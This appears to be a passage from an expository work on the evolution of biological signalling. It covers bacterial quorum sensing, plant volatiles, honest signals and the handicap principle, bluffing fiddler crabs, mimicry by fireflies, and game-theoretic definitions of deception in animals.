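If making the molecule takes a lot of energy, that suggests releasing it has some function, because otherwise a cell that saved the energy would do better. It doesn't show what the function is. The microbiologist Rosemary Redfield proposed in 2002 that a cell releases such molecules to test whether anything it secretes will quickly drift away. The molecule would then have evolved for the cell's own use, and its effect on the neighbours would be incidental. This may be true of the *Staphylococcus* peptide, even though it takes a lot of energy to make, but it fits badly with *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the bobtail squid and uses quorum sensing to control its light production.

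Signalling between species is harder to explain, because a cell that helps an unrelated species isn't helping copies of its own genes. *Evolutionary theory of bacterial quorum sensing* concludes that many of the supposed signals between species are probably cues or coercion. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, probably uses AI-2 as a cue. It makes no AI-2 itself but responds to AI-2 from the bacteria of the mouth and throat, which have no apparent reason to signal to it.

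Even the word "cue" may be too strong for some responses to AI-2. *Detection of AI-2 Receptors in Genomes of Enterobacteriaceae* points out that transporters for the sugar ribose can also take in AI-2, because the two molecules have similar structures. Many of the receptors probably acquired their role in quorum sensing later. A bacterium that absorbs AI-2 this way may be processing it as food, and a change in its genes does not necessarily mean it is using AI-2 as information about other cells.

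An interaction between two bacteria in dental plaque may be coercion. *Veillonella atypica* feeds on lactic acid, which *Streptococcus gordonii* releases when it ferments sugar. *Veillonella* also releases a chemical that makes *Streptococcus* produce more of the enzyme that breaks down starch into sugar, and so more lactic acid. *Streptococcus* gains no obvious benefit from responding, though the extra sugar might feed it too, and nobody has established why it responds.

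*Concentration-dependent activity of antibiotics in natural environments*, a review, sorts such cases by who benefits. The molecule is a signal if both parties benefit, and a cue or coercion if only one does. This test is practical because researchers can measure current benefits but can seldom observe the history of selection. However, two species can both benefit from a waste product that neither evolved to exchange, so mutual benefit shows that selection could maintain a signal, but not that it has.

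Researchers can change the conditions bacteria live in and watch what evolves, which would be impractical with owls. In *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signalling*, Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015) let bacteria evolve in populations where neighbouring cells were more or less closely related. Less signalling evolved when relatedness was low. Signalling also declined when the researchers added artificial signal, which made the concentration a worse guide to the number of cells. Production of a waste product should be much less sensitive to either change. The results are therefore strong evidence that other cells' responses helped maintain production of the signal, at least in the bacteria and conditions tested.

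The later evolution of receivers also provides evidence. Selection should make them more sensitive to a molecule if responding to it benefits them, and more resistant if the molecule manipulates them. In response to resistance, the manipulator should evolve chemicals that are harder to resist. This may be useful in medicine, because a manipulation that has survived such an arms race would probably be harder for a drug to disrupt than a signal between cooperating cells.

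Coordination by itself isn't evidence of a signal. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* models bacteria that respond to a molecule they unavoidably release when making a shared product, and finds that this link has several advantages for cooperation. The cells could appear to be signalling to one another to cooperate, but the molecule is a cue if they release it only because they can't make the product without it.

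### Plants with damaged neighbours

When an insect chews a leaf, the plant releases volatile chemicals, including those we smell in cut grass. In 1983 the ecologists Ian Baldwin and Jack Schultz tore away about 7% of the leaf area of potted poplars. Within 52 hours, both the damaged trees and undamaged poplars in the same enclosure contained more phenolics, compounds that can make leaves worse food for insects. Newspapers wrote about talking trees. Critics objected that plants sharing one chamber aren't independent, so something in the chamber other than these volatiles could have caused the change.

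Richard Karban and his colleagues later tested the idea outdoors in California. They clipped sagebrush to imitate insect damage and measured leaf damage to the wild tobacco growing beside it. Grasshoppers did less damage to tobacco next to clipped sagebrush than to tobacco next to intact sagebrush. The protection disappeared when the researchers blocked airflow between the plants, but not when they blocked contact through the soil.

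The tobacco benefits, so on Wilson's definition the sagebrush communicates with it. On every later definition, it does so only if selection favoured the release of volatiles for its effect on neighbours. That is hard to believe, since a sagebrush that protects its neighbour may be helping a competitor for water and light.

The release has several other possible explanations. Torn leaves may simply leak volatiles. Some volatiles repel insects, and others attract wasps that attack caterpillars, in which case the plant could be signalling to the wasps while its neighbours eavesdrop. Volatiles might also carry information between parts of the same plant. Karban's group found that damage to one sagebrush branch made another branch of the same bush more resistant only if air could pass between them. The branches have few internal connections, so the air may be the best route available.

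If that is their function, the plant is sending the volatiles to itself, and the neighbours that intercept them are again using a cue. This isn't strictly eavesdropping on a signal, because the definitions of a signal require an effect on *other* organisms. It is closer to Redfield's idea about bacteria.

The volatiles could still be a signal if neighbours are often close relatives, because selection could then favour releasing them to protect those relatives. In a later experiment, sagebrush suffered roughly 40% less damage next to a clipped plant that was genetically identical to it than next to a clipped, genetically different one. This result is compatible with selection for protecting relatives, but it would also be expected if plants respond best to their own volatiles because they use them internally.

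To decide between these explanations, researchers could grow plants that can and can't release the volatiles, placing each kind among relatives, among strangers and alone, and count their seeds. If releasing the volatiles raised a plant's own success, or that of its relatives, only when neighbours responded, they would probably be a signal. We won't know whether a species' volatiles are a signal to neighbours until someone does this experiment on that species in natural conditions.

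### The same act in different roles

The table gives the verdicts under the four definitions compared earlier. "Open" means the answer depends on a history of selection, or a mechanism, that nobody has established.

| Case | Adaptive for either party (1975) | Shaped to benefit the sender (1978) | Act and response each adapted to the other (2008) | Specialised to influence by informing (2013) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
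| A female frog approaches a male's call | Yes | Yes | Yes for the whine, no for the chuck | Yes |
| A bat approaches the same call | Yes | No | No | No |
| A predator backs away from a rattle | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| A squirrel judges a snake's temperature by its rattle | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bacteria of one clone respond to their own molecule | Yes | Probably, in some species | Probably, in some species | Probably, in some species |
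| *Pseudomonas* responds to AI-2 from throat bacteria | Yes, if it gains | No | No | No |
| *Streptococcus* releases more acid for *Veillonella* | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Tobacco responds to clipped sagebrush | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Sagebrush responds to a clipped relative | Yes | Open | Open | Open |

Whether a call is a signal therefore depends on the receiver, the feature of the call in question, and the period over which selection acted. A túngara frog's whine, for example, is both a signal to females and a cue to bats.

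This doesn't make everything a signal relative to something. The mouse's rustle still isn't a signal to anyone, because no receiver's response explains it. Once we name the receiver and the feature, whether the feature is a signal depends on what selection did, not on the observer's point of view, even when nobody can find out what that was.

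## Honest signals and cheating

Many senders would gain by exaggerating. A weak stag would gain by passing for a strong one, and a chick that has just eaten by passing for a hungry one. But receivers would eventually stop responding to signals that were no use to them. The puzzle is why exaggeration doesn't spread until that happens.

### What honesty means without beliefs

Biologists call a signal honest if it corresponds to some state of the sender, such as its strength, hunger or toxicity, reliably enough for receivers to keep responding to it. Unlike honesty in people, this doesn't require the sender to believe anything, so a poisonous frog's bright skin can be an honest signal. Biologists judge honesty across a whole population of senders and receivers, so a signal can be honest even if a few senders bluff.

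Exaggeration isn't necessarily dishonest. Male barn swallows grow tail streamers longer than is best for flying, and females use them to choose a mate. If better males still have longer streamers, a female can rank the males correctly even though every streamer is too long. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues therefore call a signal deceitful only if it prevents the receiver from working out the sender's true quality.

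They also note that receivers should heed a signal if doing so benefits them on average. Suppose, as an illustration, that a male who retreats from a rival's display saves 4 if the rival really is strong, and loses 1 if the rival is bluffing, compared with ignoring the display. If p is the share of displays that are bluffs, his average gain from retreating is

4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p,

which is positive as long as p is below 0.8. He should retreat even if most displays are bluffs, because a fight with a strong rival is so much worse than a missed opportunity. If a correct retreat saved only 1 and a mistaken one lost 4, he should ignore the display once more than a fifth were bluffs. In general, heeding the signal pays while p is below g/(g + l), where g is the gain from a correct response and l the loss from a mistaken one. How reliable a signal has to be thus depends on what is at stake for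 the receiver.

### Common interest, indices and punishment

A sender has no reason to exaggerate if it wants the receiver to respond correctly, as when two animals try to recognise a mate of their own species. Close relatives also share interests, though often only partly. A chick that begs for too much food takes it from its siblings, which carry many of the same genes, so it should beg less than it would if only its own survival counted.

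Biologists call signals that are reliable because senders can't fake them indices. If heavier spiders can shake their webs harder at rivals, then every spider should shake as hard as it can, and the shaking will reveal its weight. Another standard example is the red deer stag's roar. A deep roar goes with a long neck, which goes with a large body and therefore with fighting ability.

Chisausky and colleagues doubt that a stag's roar is impossible to fake. A stag could evolve a longer neck without becoming a better fighter, but the neck would probably harm him in other ways more than the deeper roar helped him. They think the only true indices are displays that directly reveal a quality. A bird's dance that requires agility, for example, is an index of its agility but not of how well it finds food.

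Punishment can keep a signal honest even if the signal takes almost no resources to make. Among paper wasps of the species *Polistes dominulus*, those with more broken-up facial markings tend to be better fighters. A poor fighter with the markings of a good one receives much more aggression from other wasps. If no wasp bluffs, none receives this extra aggression, and the signal places almost no burden on the wasps.

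The wasps needn't be enforcing a rule, since ordinary fighting could also discourage cheating. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes an early model of this by the biologist Magnus Enquist. Two animals want the same resource, and each first signals "strong" or "weak", neither of which takes effort to produce. A weak animal that signals "strong" can take the resource from other weak animals without a fight, but it also has to fight strong ones. If it loses more in those fights than it gains from the weak animals, it does better to signal "weak".

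### A signal that only the strong gain by sending

Suppose that being believed is worth 5 to a strong sender and 2 to a weak one, perhaps because a strong male can keep a territory he has won by display, while a weak male soon loses it. Either sender loses 3 by sending the signal. These numbers, like those in the table below, are illustrative. A strong sender has a net gain of 5 − 3 = 2 from signalling, whereas a weak one would get 2 − 3 = −1. Only strong males gain by sending the signal, so receivers are right to believe it.

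Any cost between 2 and 5 would have this effect. If the signal cost 1, weak males would gain by sending it too, and receivers would learn nothing from it. If it cost 6, nobody would send it.

This is a differential-benefit model because the two senders differ in how much they gain from being believed. It may apply to begging chicks. If calling attracts predators, every chick that calls runs the same risk, but a hungry chick gains more from food than a full one does. In a differential-cost model, both senders gain the same from being believed, but the weak one loses more by signalling.

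| Assumption | Strong sender's net gain | Weak sender's net gain | Is the signal honest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same cost, different benefits | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Yes |
| Same benefit, different costs | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 5 = −1 | Yes |
| Free for the strong, costly for the weak | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 5 = −1 | Yes |
| Same benefit, same cost | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | No |

A signal can therefore take a lot of effort or risk and still give receivers no information, if strong and weak senders both benefit from it. Honest senders don't have to lose anything for a signal to be honest, as long as a weak sender would lose by using it.

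Most real signals vary in strength, but the reasoning is similar. A sender should increase its display until a slight further increase would do as much harm as good. If good and poor senders reach that point at different strengths, receivers can tell them apart.

### The handicap principle

The best-known explanation of honest signals gave cost a larger role than this. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the peacock's tail evolved because it is a handicap. A male that survives with a huge tail has passed a test, so a female that chooses him can be confident of his quality. Zahavi later extended the idea to all signals and argued that waste makes them reliable.

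Critics soon found problems with the proposal. John Maynard Smith pointed out that a choosy female's offspring inherit the handicap along with the good genes, and it wasn't obvious that the benefit of the genes would outweigh the handicap. Richard Dawkins objected that by the same logic males should evolve to have only one leg and one eye. The proposal also didn't work in several mathematical models.

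In 1977 Zahavi suggested instead that males might adjust their displays to their condition, because a display of a given size harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a model based on this assumption, in which a male's chance of survival is his quality, a number between 0 and 1, raised to the power of his signal's strength. If two males have qualities of 0.9 and 0.5, increasing the signal from 1 to 2 reduces the better male's chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.81, and the worse male's from 0.5 to 0.25. Better males therefore advertise more, and females who prefer bigger displays get better males.

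Grafen concluded that he had vindicated Zahavi and that honesty requires waste. Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi, and Dawkins also changed his mind. Few biologists knew that the economist Michael Spence had already published a very similar model of job applicants. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if it taught the applicant nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get one.

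Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports Zahavi's 1977 idea and not the handicap principle. Males in the model display because displaying wins them mates, even though it lowers their survival. If a male needs a tail of a certain size to attract a female, growing it is an investment, and calling it waste ignores that selection favours reproduction as well as survival. They also find Zahavi's original argument circular, because it explains costly signals by their reliability and their reliability by their cost.

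They are right about waste, but cost can still matter. In the example where the signal costs 3 for everyone, it works only because it costs more than 2. If the cost fell below 2, weak males would copy the signal and strong males would lose their advantage. But a cost of 2.1 would work as well as a cost of 3, so nothing in the example favours waste for its own sake.

Chisausky and colleagues agree that the handicap principle is false as a claim about all costly honest signals. They keep the name "handicap hypothesis" for the narrower idea that some signals are honest because of differential costs, and that honest senders incur substantial costs. Penn and Számadó would rather drop the word "handicap", so the disagreement is mostly about names. Observation is needed to find out how many real signals fit the narrower idea. The peacock's train may not, since studies have found that males with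 longer trains take off faster than males with shorter ones.

### The cost that a cheat would pay

In Grafen's model, every male survives with a probability of 1 when his signal is 0, and any increase in the signal lowers that probability unless his quality is perfect. This is a result of the formula Grafen chose. A different formula could let males display without reducing their survival until the display became dishonest. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, accordingly attribute honesty to the fitness a signaller would lose by cheating.

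Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a general proof. Take a chick that asks its parent for an amount of food z. Let B(z) be what the food is worth to the chick, and let ẑ be the amount that is best for the parent to give a chick in that condition. The chick usually wants more than ẑ. Asking also has other effects on the chick, T(z), so its fitness is B(z) + T(z). The signal is honest and stable if the chick's fitness is highest when it asks for exactly ẑ. The proof shows that T must then have the form

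T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

where ε is any positive number. At ẑ, the slope of the chick's fitness is B′(ẑ) − B′(ẑ) = 0, and the second derivative is B″(ẑ) − B″(ẑ) − 2ε = −2ε. Since this is negative, ẑ is a peak.

D is the effect of the signal on a chick that asks honestly, and it drops out of both calculations. It can be negative, so that honest signalling harms the chick, or zero. It can also be positive, in which case the signal benefits the chick whatever the parent does.

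For example, let B(z) = 10z − z² and ẑ = 3. Three units of food are worth 21 to the chick and four are worth 24, so it would gain 3 by asking for one more. But the formula subtracts 3 + ε from its fitness for the larger request, which leaves it worse off by ε. This comparison stays the same if we add 100 to the chick's fitness, or subtract 100, regardless of how much it asks for.

When survival and mating success multiply, as in Grafen's model, the terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still be harmless or even beneficial to the signaller. The proof applies only to populations that are already honest. It doesn't show that a population will become honest, or that partly dishonest signalling can't also be stable.

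*The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) explains why males in good condition might display more even without being tested. Fitness depends on survival multiplied by mating success, so males do best with a rough balance between the two. Suppose a male in good condition has 10 units to divide between survival and display, and a male in poor condition has 6. The first does best by putting 5 into each, for a fitness of 25, and the second by putting 3 into each, for a fitness of 9. If the poorer male matched the other's display of 5, he would have 1 unit left for survival and a fitness of only 5.

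A better way to test the handicap principle is to find or create animals whose signals overstate their quality and see what happens to them. For decades, biologists instead measured how much energy honest signallers spend, which doesn't show what prevents cheating.

### Fiddler crabs with weak claws

Cheating means gaining the benefit of a signalling or cooperative system without meeting the condition or making the sacrifice that sustains it. Cheating in signalling is called bluffing. It should benefit the bluffer less as it spreads, because receivers then have more reason to ignore or test the signal. In *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, Backwell, Christy and colleagues (2000) note that theory therefore predicts a little cheating in most honest systems, although biologists had found few examples, perhaps because successful cheats are hard to detect.

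A male fiddler crab has one huge claw, which can make up 40% of his body mass. He fights with it and waves it at females. Males sometimes shed the claw during a predator attack, a fight or a difficult moult. They grow another of similar size, but it is lighter and slimmer for its length and never regains the original form.

Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, measured the claws of *Uca mjoebergi*, a small crab that lives near Darwin, Australia. They made each crab pinch a force sensor five times and recorded its strongest pinch. The 48 original claws closed harder on average than the 38 regrown ones, even after the researchers allowed for claw size. But the two groups didn't differ in how much force it took to pull them out of an artificial burrow, so males with regrown claws aren't weaker in every way.

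They also report that among crabs of a given body size, a longer claw predicts a stronger pinch if the claw is original but not if it is regrown. But the estimated effect was 0.064 for original claws and 0.041 for regrown ones, each with a standard error of about 0.025, so the data hardly distinguish the two. The direct comparison of pinching force is better evidence that regrown claws overstate their owners' strength.

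Rivals don't seem to notice whether a male's claw is regrown or original. Reaney, Milner and colleagues watched resident males for half an hour each (*The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success*, 2008). Other males challenged 28 of the 77 residents with regrown claws and 27 of the 86 with original claws, which is not a significant difference.

A bluff fails when an opponent tests it. Lailvaux and colleagues caught males, released them away from their burrows, and recorded each male's first fight with a resident.

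| Resident's claw | Intruder's claw | Fights the resident won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| Original | Regrown | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Regrown | Original | 24 of 34 (71%) |

A regrown claw was a disadvantage to a male defending a burrow but not to one attacking. Lailvaux and colleagues suggest this is because an intruder can choose his opponent, while a resident has to fight any male who challenges him. Males tend to challenge residents whose claws are about as long as their own, and an intruder with a regrown claw is then likely to have a larger body than the resident.

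Males with regrown claws also seem to have more difficulty defending a burrow over time. In 20 of 27 pairs of similar-sized neighbours, the male with the regrown claw lost his burrow first. When Reaney and colleagues released 44 males of each kind, 30 with original claws and 18 with regrown claws took a burrow from another male. The others evicted females or found empty burrows.

Females approached males with regrown claws more often, but none of the 33 males that the researchers saw obtain a mate had one. Reaney and colleagues treat this as a significant shortfall and suggest that males with regrown claws end up with worse burrows. The evidence is weak, though, because only 7.4% of males had regrown claws. We would expect two or three among 33, and chance alone would produce none about 8% of the time.

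When 7.4% of males have regrown claws, the earlier formula implies that rivals benefit from trusting claws unless a mistaken retreat loses them more than 12 times what a correct one saves. Among larger crabs, 10.7% of males have regrown claws, and the threshold is about 8 times. In some other fiddler crab populations the frequency is as high as 45%, which lowers the threshold to only slightly more than what a correct retreat saves.

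But rivals may have little effect on how rare bluffers are. Males don't shed their claws to bluff, so the number of bluffers probably depends mostly on accidents and on how well crabs survive them. Reaney and colleagues describe growing a weaker claw as making the "best of a bad job". The crabs show that a signal can survive some cheating, but they are not good evidence that receivers keep cheating rare.

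*The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* models a bluff that any male could use. Actual fighting ability depends only on body size B, but opponents perceive it as (1 + S)B, where S is the size of the signal. A male with body size 10 and signal size 0.5 seems to have an ability of 15, and so does a male with body size 12 and signal size 0.25. An opponent that sees only the combined effect can't tell which is the better fighter.

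### Cheats that mislead nobody

A press release about the crabs, *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals*, suggests that evolution may keep their cheating to a minimum, as it does in yeast. But biologists who study microbes generally use "cheat" in a different sense, such as for a bacterium that absorbs food digested by enzymes its neighbours secrete but makes little or no enzyme itself.

Suppose ten cells live together. A cell that makes the enzyme uses 2 units of energy and releases food containing 10 units, which all ten cells share equally. If every cell makes it, each gains 10 − 2 = 8. If one cell stops, it gains 9, while the others gain 9 − 2 = 7. The cheat does better than its neighbours, so cheats can spread, even though every cell would gain 0 if they all stopped.

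No cell in this example has sent a signal or received false information. The tenth cell benefits only because it has access to the food. The other nine would make just as much enzyme if they could detect exactly what it was doing but had no way to exclude it. The crab's bluff, by contrast, depends on a rival's mistake. If rivals could see that a regrown claw was weak, its owner would lose the benefit of looking strong.

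Relatedness can limit both kinds of cheating. A bacterium surrounded by close relatives harms copies of its own genes if it takes food without contributing, just as a greedy chick harms its siblings. But in bacteria, relatedness protects a food supply rather than the accuracy of a signal.

A cell can also mislead its neighbours and fail to contribute at the same time. In quorum sensing, a cell may release the signalling molecule that prompts its neighbours to make a shared enzyme, but make no enzyme itself. The signal misinforms the neighbours if they respond to it because it normally indicates how many cells will contribute. If it indicates only how many cells are present, it is accurate, and the cell is merely failing to contribute.

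Deception can also occur without cheating. The owl uses a cue, and the mouse that flicks a pebble makes that cue misleading. The mouse is not cheating, because owls and mice have no signalling system or cooperative arrangement whose benefits it could take without contributing.

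## Deception without intention

In everyday speech, to deceive people is to make them believe something false on purpose. A mouse that flicks a pebble probably isn't trying to change what the owl believes, and a harmless fly that looks like a honeybee surely isn't trying to mislead its predators. Biologists still want to call some of these cases deception, so most of them ask whether the sender benefits from misleading the receiver, not whether it means to. This works well, but it becomes difficult to apply when one has to decide what to compare the benefit with, or when receivers come to expect deception.

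### A benefit in place of an intention

Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, start from a definition of deception that Mitchell proposed in 1986. Deception occurs when a receiver registers something, Y, from a sender and responds in a way that would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. An alarm call given when no predator is near meets this definition if it makes other animals flee.

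The trouble, which Mitchell saw himself, is that the definition also covers mistakes. Suppose a vervet monkey takes a stork for an eagle, calls, and runs for the bushes with everyone else. It has misled the others, but it hasn't tricked them. Asking whether the monkey meant to mislead them would separate the two cases, but intentions and beliefs are hard to measure in animals. Searcy and Nowicki therefore add a benefit to the sender, in the usual sense of fitness:

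1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a sender.
2. The receiver responds in a way that (a) benefits the sender and (b) is appropriate if Y means X.
3. X is not the case.

Biologists call this functional deception. The monkey that mistook the stork gained nothing when the others ran, so Searcy and Nowicki would call its alarm an error. They don't deny that some animals have intentions, but they argue that a false alarm helps or harms the caller and its listeners just as much whether or not the caller intended anything. They conclude that the caller's mental state makes little difference to how selection acts on the behaviour.

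The definition requires a biologist to know what Y means to the receiver. Searcy and Nowicki infer this from what usually accompanies Y and whether the receiver's response suits it, but the inference can be wrong. Suppose larger male frogs have deeper calls and females approach deep calls. A biologist might conclude that a deep call means a large male, even if females actually benefit from choosing older males. A small, old male with a deep call would then seem to be deceiving females when he was giving them exactly the information they needed.

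A lucky gain isn't enough to make a signal deceptive, either. If the monkey that mistook the stork found a fruit that another monkey dropped as it fled, its alarm would still be a mistake. Fallis and Lewis (2017) explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that the benefit has to account for the misleading signal, as an intention would, so that the receiver isn't misled by accident. A benefit does this if it reinforces the behaviour through selection or learning. The benefit can also go to the sender's relatives.

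### Fireflies that answer the wrong males

The standard example is a firefly. Males of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and females of their species answer from the grass. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, eat other fireflies. Naturalists had long known this because they had left mixed collections in one container overnight and found a single *Photuris* female among the remains of the others.

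Lloyd (1965), in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*, reported how female *Photuris* fireflies catch *Photinus* males in the wild. He was looking for *Photinus* females by imitating the males with a pocket flashlight, and five times *Photuris* females answered him. He watched one of them in Florida for half an hour. Males of the local *Photinus* species gave two pulses, and she answered twelve males with a single flash about a second after the second pulse, as their own females do. She dimmed her light as they came closer. The twelfth male landed about 7 centimetres from her, and Lloyd soon found her chewing on the male.

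Searcy and Nowicki's conditions fit this case well:

1. The male registers Y, a flash with the right delay.
2. He flies towards it, which (a) may provide the female with a meal and (b) is appropriate if the flash means X, that a female of his species is there.
3. No such female is there.

Besides calories, *Photuris* females get lucibufagins from the males they eat. These defensive chemicals, which the females can't make themselves, protect them and their eggs from predators.

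However, eleven of Lloyd's twelve males got away. Maquitico and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, followed hunting *Photuris* females in a Mexican forest, and only 9 of their 92 observations ended in a capture. They also cite a female of another species that answered 25 males before catching one. A strict reading of condition 2 excludes every male that escapes, because his approach gave the female nothing. It seems better to count the average benefit. Answering males is worthwhile for a female if she catches one often enough, and that benefit explains the flashes that fail as well as those that succeed.

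### Skyrms's definition

Searcy and Nowicki have to say what the flash means. In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to avoid this by defining deception in terms of only probabilities and payoffs. He counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls misinformation deception if it is "sent systematically and benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver".

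Suppose, for illustration, that a patch of grass contains a *Photinus* female with probability 0.4, a *Photuris* female with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.5. At first only *Photinus* females give the *Photinus* flash, so a flash raises the probability of a *Photinus* female to 1. Then a mutant *Photuris* female copies it. Her flash lowers the probability of a *Photuris* female from 0.1 to almost 0, even though one is there. She gets a meal, and the male may lose his life. If the behaviour spreads because of those meals, it is also systematic.

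These probabilities follow from how often females send the signal in each state. They are not the male's beliefs, so the definition can apply even to bacteria.

Skyrms doesn't state what he compares the payoffs with, but Fallis and Lewis infer from his examples that he compares them with what the sender and receiver would have got if the receiver had known the true state. On this reading, the sender benefits if it does better than that, and the receiver suffers if it does worse.

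### A game with three kinds of female

One of Skyrms's examples shows what follows from this. Fallis and Lewis illustrate it with an imaginary species in which females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, each with probability 1/3. A male receives a signal from a female and then chooses where to mate. The table lists the female's payoff first.

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
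| State 1: terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2: amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3: aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females both prefer the beach. A male who knows which he has met prefers dry land for the terrestrial one and water for the amphibious one. Without information, his best choice is water, with an average payoff of 20/3, or about 6.7.

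In what Fallis and Lewis call System 1.1, terrestrial and amphibious females both send the signal M1, and aquatic females send M2. When a male receives M1, the female is equally likely to be terrestrial or amphibious. Dry land and water would each earn him 5 on average, and the beach earns him 8, so he chooses the beach.

When an amphibious female sends M1, the probability that she is amphibious rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but so does the probability that she is terrestrial. Skyrms counts the signal as misleading because it raises the probability of a false state. The female gets a payoff of 10, compared with 2 if the male knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Because the misleading signal benefits her at his expense, it meets Skyrms's definition of deception.

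Fallis and Lewis think this is wrong. If a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third cup and find nothing, your probabilities for the other two rise from 1/3 to 1/2, even though one of them is also empty. Nobody would say that lifting the third cup misled you, since it ruled out a false possibility. M1 does the same for the male by ruling out an aquatic female.

Skyrms's test also has odd consequences when evidence comes in stages. Suppose state 1 is true and some evidence moves the probabilities of the three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). The evidence counts as misleading because it raises the probability of state 2, which is false. If further evidence moves the probabilities back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), it counts as misleading too, because it raises the probability of state 3.

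Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal is misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy. The logarithmic rule uses only the probability of the true state. The Brier rule assigns 1 to the true state and 0 to the others, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the receiver's probabilities, so a lower score is better. The amphibious female's M1 improves the Brier score from 0.67 to 0.5. The new probabilities are also more accurate under the logarithmic rule, so M1 isn't misleading under either.

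In System 1.2, by contrast, terrestrial females send M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 with probability 2/9, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send a third signal, M3. After M1, the female is terrestrial with probability 7/9 and amphibious with probability 2/9. The male would now earn 7.8 on average by choosing dry land, which is still less than the 8 he would earn at the beach, so he chooses the beach. He also chooses the beach after M2.

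When an amphibious female sends M1 in this system, the probability of her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The probability that she is aquatic correctly falls to 0, but the Brier score still worsens from 0.67 to 1.21. The signal is therefore misleading by both Skyrms's test and Fallis and Lewis's.

The difference also matters for Skyrms's claim against Immanuel Kant, who held that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms describes a variant of the game in which every signal counts as deceptive even though neither party could do better by changing its behaviour. Fallis and Lewis reply that the signals in this variant only rule out false states, so none of them is deceptive.

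### What the sender's payoff is compared with

When the amphibious female sends M1 in System 1.2, the male chooses the beach and she gets 10. If he knew her type, he would choose the water and she would get 2, so by Skyrms's standard she gains 8. But if she sent M2, which would be accurate, he would still choose the beach and she would still get 10, so she gains nothing by misleading him instead.

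Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms uses the wrong standard, and they give examples where it errs in both directions. In a second game, a misleading signal earns the sender 4. Skyrms counts this as a benefit because the sender would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But a different signal, which carries no information, would earn the sender 12. The signals the sender uses in that state earn 4.5 on average, so selection would make the misleading signal rarer, and sending it could be a mere mistake.

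In a third game, a sender in state 2 has only two signals. It gets 2 if it sends the one that senders in state 3 use, and 5 if it sends the one that normally goes with state 1. At one stage in the evolution of this game, senders in state 2 use the state 1 signal with probability 2/7, which lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9, as in System 1.2. Selection favours this use because the sender gets 5 instead of 2. But sender and receiver would both get 10 if the receiver knew the true state, so by Skyrms's standard the sender doesn't benefit. He therefore can't call this deception, even though the signal is misleading and selection favours it.

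| Signal | Sender's payoff | If the receiver knew the truth | Best other signal | Deceptive for Skyrms? | For Fallis and Lewis? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 from an amphibious female, System 1.1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | Yes | No, it isn't misleading |
| M1 from an amphibious female, System 1.2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading signal in the second game | 4 | 0 | 12 | Yes | Not necessarily |
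| Misleading signal in the third game | 5 | 10 | 2 | No | Yes |

If the benefit is supposed to explain why the sender sends a signal, it is better to compare the signal's payoff with the payoffs from other signals the sender could send than with the payoff if the receiver knew the truth. A sender usually can't make the receiver know the truth, so selection doesn't depend on how the signal's payoff compares with that one.

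By this standard, though, System 1.2 is a doubtful example of deception. Fallis and Lewis defend it by arguing that the females get the highest possible payoff in every state. They admit that selection wouldn't increase the misleading use of M1, but point out that selection wouldn't reduce it either. They add that many other stable arrangements of the game include misleading signals.

This explains why the misleading signal can persist, but females earn just as much in System 1.1, where nobody is misled. In both systems, they benefit because the male can't tell terrestrial females from amphibious ones well enough to risk leaving the beach. M1 adds nothing to that benefit by shifting the odds towards the wrong type. The third game is a much clearer case of deception, since the sender earns more because the receiver mistakes it for something else.

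Fallis and Lewis also drop Skyrms's requirement that deception leave the receiver worse off, which Searcy and Nowicki's definition never included. White lies told to spare someone embarrassment are still deceptive. The receiver's loss also doesn't help explain why the sender sent the signal. Skyrms himself didn't consider this requirement very important.

The simple view that remains is that a deceptive signal is a misleading signal that benefits its sender. Fallis and Lewis don't claim to have a complete formal version of this view, but they think the clear cases can be recognized without one. Accuracy can be measured in several ways, and a signal can be "no accident" either because it is part of a stable arrangement or because selection is making it more common.

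### Departing from what other senders do

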